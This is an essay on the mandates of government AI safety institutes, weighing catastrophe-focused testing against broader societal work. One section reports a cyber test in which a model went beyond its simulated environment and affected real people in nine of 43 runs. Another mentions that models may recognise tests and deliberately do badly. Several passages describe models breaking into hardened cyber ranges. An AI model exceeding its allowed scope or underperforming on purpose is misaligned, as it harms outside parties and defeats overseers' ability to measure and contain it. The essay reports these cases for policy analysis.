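Control over the institute was changing more than its mandate was. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

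The Associated Press story of 8 November, which ABC News carried, described the arrangement as informal and relied on two former officials who would not give their names. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both outcomes are possible, and neither side could point to a case in which the new arrangement had changed a test result.

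### Did a narrower mandate keep politics out?

Dropping fairness and misinformation may have helped the institute survive, because it removed an obvious reason for Republican opposition. The institute's staff faced dismissal in February 2025, but by May 2026 it had agreements with five leading American developers, and OpenAI was urging policymakers to give it more money and support. But the administration had other reasons to keep the institute, including wanting to measure Chinese models, so an institute with a broader remit might have survived too.

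The institute's record before 2025 is a reason to doubt that narrow work offers much protection. Its published tests of leading models under Biden were already narrow, but it still became a target when the government changed. Its name and its association with Biden probably mattered more than anything it had tested. The 2024 warning about how conservatives might come to see "AI safety" was therefore right.

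The institute still had to make political judgements under its narrower mandate. It dropped questions about fairness that American law at least partly settles, then took on questions about Chinese propaganda that required officials to judge political claims. Both parties may be comfortable with that choice, since neither wants to defend the Chinese government's account of its own history. But a government with a method for scoring political narratives could later apply it to other subjects.

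The disputes of 2026 were about who would lead the institute, who would control it and whether the public could read its findings, and had little to do with bias. The focus on security may even have made these disputes worse. The White House has strong reasons to want early control of information about what a model can do in a cyberattack, and it can justify keeping those findings secret more easily than a report on unfair loans. An administration can also replace the director or stop publication regardless of which harms the institute studies.

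These newer disputes do not follow party lines as closely as the one over bias. Budd, a Republican, wanted the reports back. The Federation of American Scientists, which favours a body focused on severe risks, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge.

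## Does a narrow focus on catastrophic risk produce better work?

Supporters of a focus on catastrophic risk make a practical case as well as a political one. They argue that a small technical body will do better work if it has fewer jobs, and they give five reasons, some much stronger than others. They say that only governments have the secret knowledge needed to test models for weapons risks, that specialists are scarce, that a catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from mistakes, that companies share models more readily with a body that has a limited purpose, and that other agencies already deal with everyday harms.

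### Which tests need a government?

The secrecy argument is most convincing for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because governments restrict much of what a tester would need to know about them.

Developers make such judgements themselves. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Officials who can see classified research are better placed than most outsiders to check that judgement.

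Cybersecurity depends less on state secrets. The UK institute built its hardest simulated network with SpecterOps, an American security company. Private testers also do detailed work of their own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, and neither solved any in the top "elite" category.

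A government's main advantage in this field is that it can act on the results. The UK institute (AISI) says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it tracks progress to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. The government also has its own networks to defend. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an official case study, describes a centre run by the NCSC and the science department that has been exploring how to use frontier models for cyber defence across the public sector.

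Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep some weapons-related testing inside government. It is a weaker reason for the same body to avoid other subjects, though clearance and publication rules could make open research harder for its other researchers.

### How many specialists does each harm need?

AI companies compete with governments for the same specialists and usually pay more. Whether this favours a narrow mandate depends on how many people an institute needs in an area to produce trustworthy results.

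A hypothetical institute divides its 60 evaluators equally among the harms it covers. Each team needs some minimum number of specialists to design good tests, run them and notice when something has gone wrong. The table uses two hypothetical values for that minimum.

| Areas covered | Evaluators in each | If each area needs 12 | If each area needs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 15 | All four succeed | All four succeed |
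| **8** | 7.5 | All eight fail | All eight succeed |

If every area needs 12 specialists, the institute can cover at most five areas. Expanding from four areas to eight would leave it without reliable results in any of them, including the original four. If five specialists are enough, the narrow institute has ten more than the minimum in each area. These extra specialists would still improve its work, but four new teams might well add more.

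In practice, some harms need larger teams than others. Suppose that three areas need at least 12 people each and the others need at least five. The first three take 36 people, and the remaining 24 are enough for four smaller teams, so the institute can cover seven areas reliably. Scarcity is a strong argument against spreading people evenly and thinly, but it does not show that an institute should cover only catastrophic risks.

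Cyberattacks and biology are probably among the more demanding risks to test. The UK institute's newest simulated network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Biology testers have to recruit experts for comparison and check some results in a laboratory. Loss of control is probably demanding to test too, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently or deliberately do badly.

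A simple test of bias takes relatively few resources. Staff had results from the 2023 career-advice experiment before the institute opened. But some societal harms take far more work to study. The institute's work on persuasion needed large-scale experiments, and finding out whether hiring software makes people miss out on jobs would require employers' data as well as a model. The institute does not appear to publish the size of each team, so sorting the harms in this way is a matter of judgement.

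The example's assumption that each evaluator works on one subject also does not always hold, because some engineers can serve every team. For instance, AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps testers follow what an AI agent did during a long task. Shared tools reduce the resources needed to cover each additional area.

### Harms that leave no second chance

If a bank's software rejects applicants unfairly, a regulator can find the pattern and order the bank to change the software and compensate them. No comparable remedy exists after someone releases an engineered virus. Knowledge gained before a catastrophe is therefore more useful than the same knowledge gained afterwards, and an institute with early access to models is well placed to provide it.

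The speed of progress strengthens this argument. The UK institute estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. If today's models can handle one-hour tasks, models a year later will handle tasks of just under three hours at the slower rate and almost six hours at the faster one. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, though the institute was unsure whether they marked a new trend.

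This is a good reason to put catastrophic risks first when staff are short. It is a weaker reason to exclude everything else, because some everyday harms are also permanent for the people who suffer them. A patient whose treatment a faulty system delays may never recover the lost months. Early warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and most institutes cannot stop a release.

### What the UK institute has learned about cyberattacks

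The UK institute has the best public record of detailed testing, so the benefits of focus should be easiest to see there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks by then, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. A few months later GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

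Testing a model on separate tasks shows less than testing it on a complete attack, so the institute also builds cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where a model must complete a series of steps, such as finding a weak machine, stealing login details and moving deeper into the system. The first range that a model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute can also reuse a range to compare models. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the latest leading models.

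The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its early ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It promised harder tests and then built a series of them, including Zero Energy.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network in three separately managed parts, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. It had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password, and the testers did not tell it how. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike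 The Last Ones, the network had no planted way in.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones** | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower** (7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** (no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

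The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. The NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

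The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded. It also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the difference between the models is more informative than the perfect scores. The institute noted that a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

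Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Constantin reports that one GPT-6.2 Astra run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Two models now have perfect scores, so the range cannot show whether the next model is better. A supporter of a narrow focus could reasonably conclude that the institute needs even more cyber specialists. But the result also shows that a well-staffed team can spend five months on a test that is too easy by the time anyone uses it.

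### When a cyber test reached real people

The institute's expertise did not prevent a serious failure in 2026. While testing Claude Mythos 5, staff asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute later described this as "a small number of runs", but it was about one in five.

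The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made with the NCSC's support. Staff tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how they designed the tests and environments. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its work.

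Similar incidents had happened to other teams in the industry. The institute also learned something useful from its mistake, and in October it published an investigation of why the model had behaved as it did. Still, a body that tests dangerous capabilities needs people who can contain them as well as people who can measure them, and an institute that took on this work with a handful of staff could itself cause harm.

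### What it has learned about chemistry and biology

The institute first tested models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Staff wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scores were up to 60% above the expert baseline.

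Knowing the answers is different from being able to carry out an experiment, so the institute also asked models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A language model graded each protocol from 1 to 10, with a score below 5 meaning that at least one essential part was missing. To check the scores, the institute had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. They also became better than human experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong, by up to 90% on the institute's measure.

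In the study most relevant to the risk of misuse, the institute asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models clearly helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

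Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 is easy to misread as producing 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, to use an invented figure, their odds would have been one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives the group with AI a success rate of about 54%, which is about 2.7 times as high.

This is much better evidence than a quiz score, because it measures how much a model helps the people who might need it most. But to make a virus, a beginner would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a sound plan. In other tests, models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete the whole design.

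The institute has published less about chemistry and biology in 2026 than about cyberattacks. In October it released two studies of specialised biological tools. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the originals less effective. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse, which is sensible but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

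### Focus, money or access?

The institute could hardly have done this work without concentrating on it. Staff returned to the same questions for years and improved the tests as they found weaknesses in them. One such improvement was the move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy, which an institute that changed subjects every year would have struggled to make.

But other institutes have a similar focus without a similar record. The American and South Korean institutes also prioritize severe risks, but they have far smaller budgets, and the American one has reportedly stopped publishing reviews of leading American models. The UK institute is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Stan. It also had early access to leading American models for most of its history. Pay is a less likely explanation for its record than funding or access, since it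 attracts specialists despite paying less than the companies.

The UK institute still works on wider subjects. Since its change of name, AISI has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users, how AI can assist fraud, and how much it raises productivity at work. Its December 2025 report listed societal impacts among the subjects it studies, and found that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The best evidence for depth therefore comes from an institute that gives priority to severe risks but also covers other subjects.

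A fair test would compare a narrowly focused institute with one that had a broad mandate and the same money, staff and access, but no such broad institute exists. The narrow focus probably helped, but the American and South Korean cases suggest that money and access mattered at least as much.

### Does a limited purpose win access?

A developer might well prefer a tester that examines only a few risks. It knows roughly what a test of hacking skills will involve, whereas an open-ended study of effects on society could lead to embarrassment or new rules. But there is little evidence that companies have acted on this preference. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with the UK institute on societal resilience as well as on high-risk capabilities and safeguards. The voice-technology company ElevenLabs had agreed in February to explore the societal implications of its products along with their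 security.

Companies may care more about whether the testers can tell them anything useful. The institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, an expert needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. A developer can use such findings to improve its product, and may share its next model for that reason.

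The interruption of British access in September and October 2026 was unrelated to the breadth of the institute's mandate. It began with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later requested an American review. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

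The gap was longer than the 17 days between the reports of this request and of its reversal. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, almost six weeks before news of the reversal. The institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests for most of September, so it could not have tested the model fully even with access.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that access returned after behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. About a month later, from 10 to 13 November, the institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of its most impressive evidence therefore depended on a minister's lobbying as well as its own skill.

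A focus on security may even make the institute's access to models easier to lose. The institute most wants early access to models that are good at hacking, and the US government has most reason to examine those models first. Much of the work on bias could use models already on sale, without any foreign government's approval.

### Harms outside the chosen areas

Supporters of a narrow mandate expect other agencies to handle everyday harms. A regulator that has supervised banks for decades knows more about unfair lending than a team of machine-learning engineers, and should keep responsibility for it if it has enough staff and technical skill. But the regulator will usually encounter a model only after release, inside a bank's product, and may have no way to examine the model itself.

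Good results in one area also provide no information about another. After 12 successful attacks on Zero Energy, the UK institute knows a good deal about how GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into networks, but those runs cannot show whether the model gives women worse career advice than men. A minister comparing the risks would find precise figures for hacking but none for discrimination, and could easily conclude that the model does not discriminate.

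Developers do some of this testing themselves. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, including tests for bias and users' wellbeing, and reported mixed results compared with the previous model. Bias is outside the UK institute's focus, so it has published nothing comparable that the public could use to check such findings.

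## What do critics say a catastrophe-only mandate gets wrong?

Critics make four objections to a narrow mandate. The first is that an institute that ignores the harms people report will lose public consent. The second is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The third is that small harms can add up to large ones that tests of a model alone will miss. The fourth is that a focus on security brings an institute too close to defence agencies and AI companies. Each objection rests on different evidence, so answering one may not answer the others.

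Few of these critics were writing about a catastrophe-only mandate. Most had in mind the British institute, which also works on fraud and child sexual abuse, or the American institute in 2024, when outsiders were still unsure what it would cover.

### Does a narrow mandate lose public consent?

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the British institute would explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Fifteen months after it opened, ministers said it would not focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He warned that public opinion could turn against AI if the government failed to act on such risks.

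Critics' argument concerns public consent as well as bias. An institute needs public money and needs people to believe its findings. Someone who has lost a benefit because of a faulty program may not be reassured that officials have tested models' ability to answer questions about viruses.

British surveys show strong demand for protection from everyday harms. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey of adults that the research organisation carried out for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI* lists false information, financial fraud and deepfakes among the harms in the survey's findings, and reports that 88% of respondents thought the government or regulators should have the power to stop the use of a seriously harmful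 product.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 39% of the public were worried about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. An institute whose mandate leaves out discrimination may therefore lose the most support among the people with the most reason to want its help.

The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned another poll, of 1,928 adults, in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

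American polls show similar unease, with jobs a frequent worry. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) found that young people were growing more concerned and feared for jobs. In June 2026, more than half of Americans feared job losses from AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). A Chapman University survey that October found that people feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

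But the public is afraid of catastrophe too. Most Americans now think AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control, and Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) mentions hacking alongside job loss as a reason for negative views. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). An institute that studies loss of control is therefore working on a problem many people care about.

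The surveys are also weak evidence about what an AI safety institute should cover. People want somebody to be able to withdraw harmful products, which most institutes cannot do, however broad their mandates. A government could satisfy much of this demand by strengthening other regulators. The British institute already covers one of the harms in the 2024 survey, financial fraud. Some questions were also easy to agree with, because few people would say they wanted unsafe products. In the 2025 poll, for example, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe.

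Another version of the objection is about who decides what "safe AI" means. The Ada Lovelace Institute made that question one of its five proposed tests for a British AI bill in August 2025, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). A minister can fairly answer that elected governments decide and that Parliament can question them, although ministers narrowed the British mandate by announcement, without asking Parliament to vote.

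### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In the headline of a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial also said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or permanent collapse.

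Some critics think the distraction serves companies' interests. An opinion piece in Undark, a science magazine, asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the warnings about extinction. One possible reason it gave was that warning about a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with present harms. The piece also said there was no obvious path from existing models to one that could get round every effort to contain it. Tests have since weakened that point. Models have broken into the British institute's hardest simulated network and, in a separate test, gone beyond the test environment. Companies may still find it convenient to talk about the distant future, but severe risks are no longer confined to it.

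*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on whether warnings that AI threatens humanity change what people worry about. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

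Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows the average effect of reading the catastrophe headlines. Positive numbers mean more concern.

| Study | Participants | Capability to cause catastrophe (1–5 scale) | Capability to cause present harms (1–5 scale) | Impact of present harms (1–10 scale) |
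|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2024** | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 | +0.18 | Not measured this way |
| **May 2024** | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not measured this way | Not measured this way | −0.42 |
| **June 2024** | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they also adjusted for this. Both February results and the June increase in concern about catastrophe remained significant. The −0.42 in May is the only figure here that supports the distraction objection, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold after adjustment. The larger June study showed no such drop. People also consistently thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophe.

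This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. Hoes said in a University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The participants read only five headlines and answered immediately, so the experiments did not test the effects of years of such coverage.

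The experiments also did not test how governments behave. A voter can worry about both biological weapons and biased lending, but an institute with a fixed budget has to choose how its staff spend their time. The British institute's bias tests ended as its work on severe risks grew, although its social science continued. The distraction objection is therefore more plausible as a claim about budgets than about public opinion. Supporting the budget claim would require different evidence, such as proof that money for testing catastrophic risks would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

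### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that catastrophe and everyday harm may not be separate problems, although the objections about consent and distraction accept that they are. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause civilisation to collapse. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources that people need to live. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

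| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| **Spread** | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular groups of connected sectors |
| **Collapse** | Follows directly from the system's actions | Follows a trigger, after years of growing weakness |
| **Oversight Kasirzadeh recommends** | Central control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | A network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data |

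Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one, already unstable markets crash and people who no longer believe official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

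An institute with a catastrophe-only mandate might well test for the cyberattack in this story, but it would have no reason to study the loss of trust or jobs that made the attack so destructive.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, arguing that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This is less convincing for a small institute, which needs to know what to measure next year. The scenario also shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

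The sociological objection is harder to answer. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like Kasirzadeh's include the feedback that makes harm worse but leave out the feedback that slows it. People who lose their jobs or privacy are likely to organise, vote and protest, and may change the course of events long before a collapse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and leaves open when such corrections would stop working. But the 2040 scenario contains little successful resistance, and Jedlička is probably right that this makes it less realistic.

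Many experts think that harms usually classed as societal could become catastrophic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds, revising their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies added no new safeguards. False information was among the five most severe risks. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment above 10%.

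These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which included either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Job losses could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. Supporters of a narrow mandate can also cite the study, because dangerous capabilities, the category that most resembles what institutes test for, had the highest chance of catastrophe among the most severe risks, at 21.5%.

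### What does a test of a model miss?

Critics also doubt that testing a model reveals how much harm it will do, even when the harm does not accumulate. For Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations and found three main limitations:

- A developer can make a model look better by training it on the test questions, or by choosing which tests to run.
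- Small changes made after a test can alter how a model behaves, so the version that the testers saw may differ from the one people use.
- Safety depends on the setting. A test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it, because the app may have different users and a different purpose.

Academics and civil society groups made a similar argument at a listening session with the American institute's staff on 13 September 2024, which Alondra Nelson helped moderate. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records one participant's view that safety "is not a model property" but concerns how a model interacts with people and its surroundings. Participants wanted anthropologists and other social scientists to help design the tests. An anthropologist might notice, for example, that a model misunderstands an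 expression in a language that few of its developers speak.

In May 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the president, warned the institute against a "narrow view" of safety. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) cited research showing that 86% of generative AI evaluations measured what a system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society. The committee compared AI with older technologies, whose failures often had both human and technical causes. Its examples included the Chernobyl disaster and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge.

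Testers who read a chatbot's replies one at a time may miss some harms. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps offering them, until the person finds it harder to consider any other.

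Li and colleagues call the failure to look for such patterns "trajectory neglect". They think it happens partly because gradual harms are less vivid than disasters, and partly because such harms are hard to measure and trace to a cause. If a lonely person uses a chatbot and becomes lonelier, the chatbot may have caused the change, or the person may have used it because they were already becoming isolated. The researchers stress that their example is hypothetical and that long use can also help people. Studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness.

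However, better methods do not always require a broader mandate. An institute can study people as well as models while covering only a short list of harms. Britain's AI Security Institute studied a severe risk by measuring how well beginners could write virus protocols with a model's help. The institute also says its RealityTest benchmark draws on how real users question an AI system about what it is.

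Laboratory tests also work well for some dangers. If a model can break into a hardened network during a test, a government has reason to act without waiting for months of use. But the critics are right that such tests cannot show whether a chatbot gradually isolates its users. Finding that out would require months-long studies, and probably data that only companies hold.

### Who gets too close to whom?

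Some critics worry about capture, meaning that an institute may come to serve the organisations it works with. The AI Now Institute raised this objection when Britain renamed its institute, partly on security grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, warned that frontier models used in defence have weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from models trained on it. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate these dangers, but feared that superficial checks would give such systems official approval before they were ready, and wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

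Other critics worried more about companies. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests suit companies better than they suit regulators or the public. Commercial pressure leads large developers to focus on performance and on problems that could damage their reputations, which may not be the ones that harm society most. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted reports that three of the four major developers had not given the British institute the early access it had requested. Access improved later that year but remained voluntary.

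At the American listening session, participants complained that safety discussions sometimes gave too much weight to the practices behind one large proprietary model. They wanted smaller companies and developers of open models to take part. Some also suggested that governments ask how AI safety debates affect who holds power, instead of only asking civil society groups to list harms.

Defenders of a security focus can reply that institutes need these relationships. Defence scientists know things about weapons that outsiders cannot learn, and a developer can refuse to show its unreleased model to testers it distrusts. A broader mandate would not remove institutes' dependence on companies and might increase it, because studying bias or emotional reliance in ordinary use would require companies' usage records as well as their models.

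Companies do not always prefer a mandate limited to catastrophe, so the disagreement is not simply between industry and the public. The advisory committee that called for an "expansive" American institute included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as researchers and a trade union representative.

The worry about security agencies has more support. Governments can justify secrecy more easily on security grounds, as the reported halt to the American institute's reviews of leading models suggests. No public evidence shows that defence agencies have changed any institute's findings, but outsiders cannot easily check secret findings. Clear publication rules and a legal right to examine models would address this problem more directly than extending the mandate to cover bias.

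### What the critics want instead

The critics all dislike narrow mandates, but they agree less than this suggests. The American advisory committee wanted the institute itself to cover near-term and long-term risks, simple decision-making software as well as frontier models, and effects on society. Participants in the listening session also wanted a "spectrum of risks" covered, including bias and failures in services such as water supply. Neither group wanted the institute to abandon security.

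The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 proposal gave regulators a bigger role. Britain's AI Safety Institute would help them test products in particular settings, and would also study less advanced systems and the people who use them. Parliament would give both the safety institute and the regulators powers to demand information and block unsafe releases. That would be a larger change than restoring bias to a list of research subjects, because it would make the safety institute a regulator.

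In its statement on the renaming, AI Now asked for independence from industry but did not call for a broader institute. Kasirzadeh proposes leaving the most advanced systems to a central body and spreading the monitoring of accumulative risks across many others. Someone could accept the argument about small harms adding up and still want an AI safety institute to keep a narrow mandate, provided that other bodies monitored the harms outside it and shared their findings.

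The critics also differ over who should get the funding. The advisory committee wanted substantial funding for the American institute, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies, and more money for research on how AI affects people in practice. An essay from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argues that no field has made a technology safer by narrowing the expertise it draws on, and points to universities and research programmes that already study responsible AI. A government that agreed could fund those researchers directly instead of hiring its own.

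The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan would be expensive. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run well, far above the British safety institute's current budget, and thought regulating AI might cost even more. It suggested that companies might have to pay part of this through fees or levies, as they do in pharmaceuticals and finance.

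## Who deals with the harms an institute leaves out?

Supporters of a narrow mandate assume that other public bodies will deal with the harms an institute leaves out. To do that, a body needs three things:

- **Legal power** over the harm, so that it can demand documents, order changes or impose penalties.
- **Technical skill**, so that its staff can work out what the software did and why.
- **Access to the model's developer**, in case the fault lies in the model and not in the product that uses it.

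Regulators' greatest strength is usually their legal power, and their greatest weakness is access. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for organisations that deal directly with the public, such as employers, banks and broadcasters, but a model's developer may be two contracts away from the person harmed.

### Britain's existing regulators

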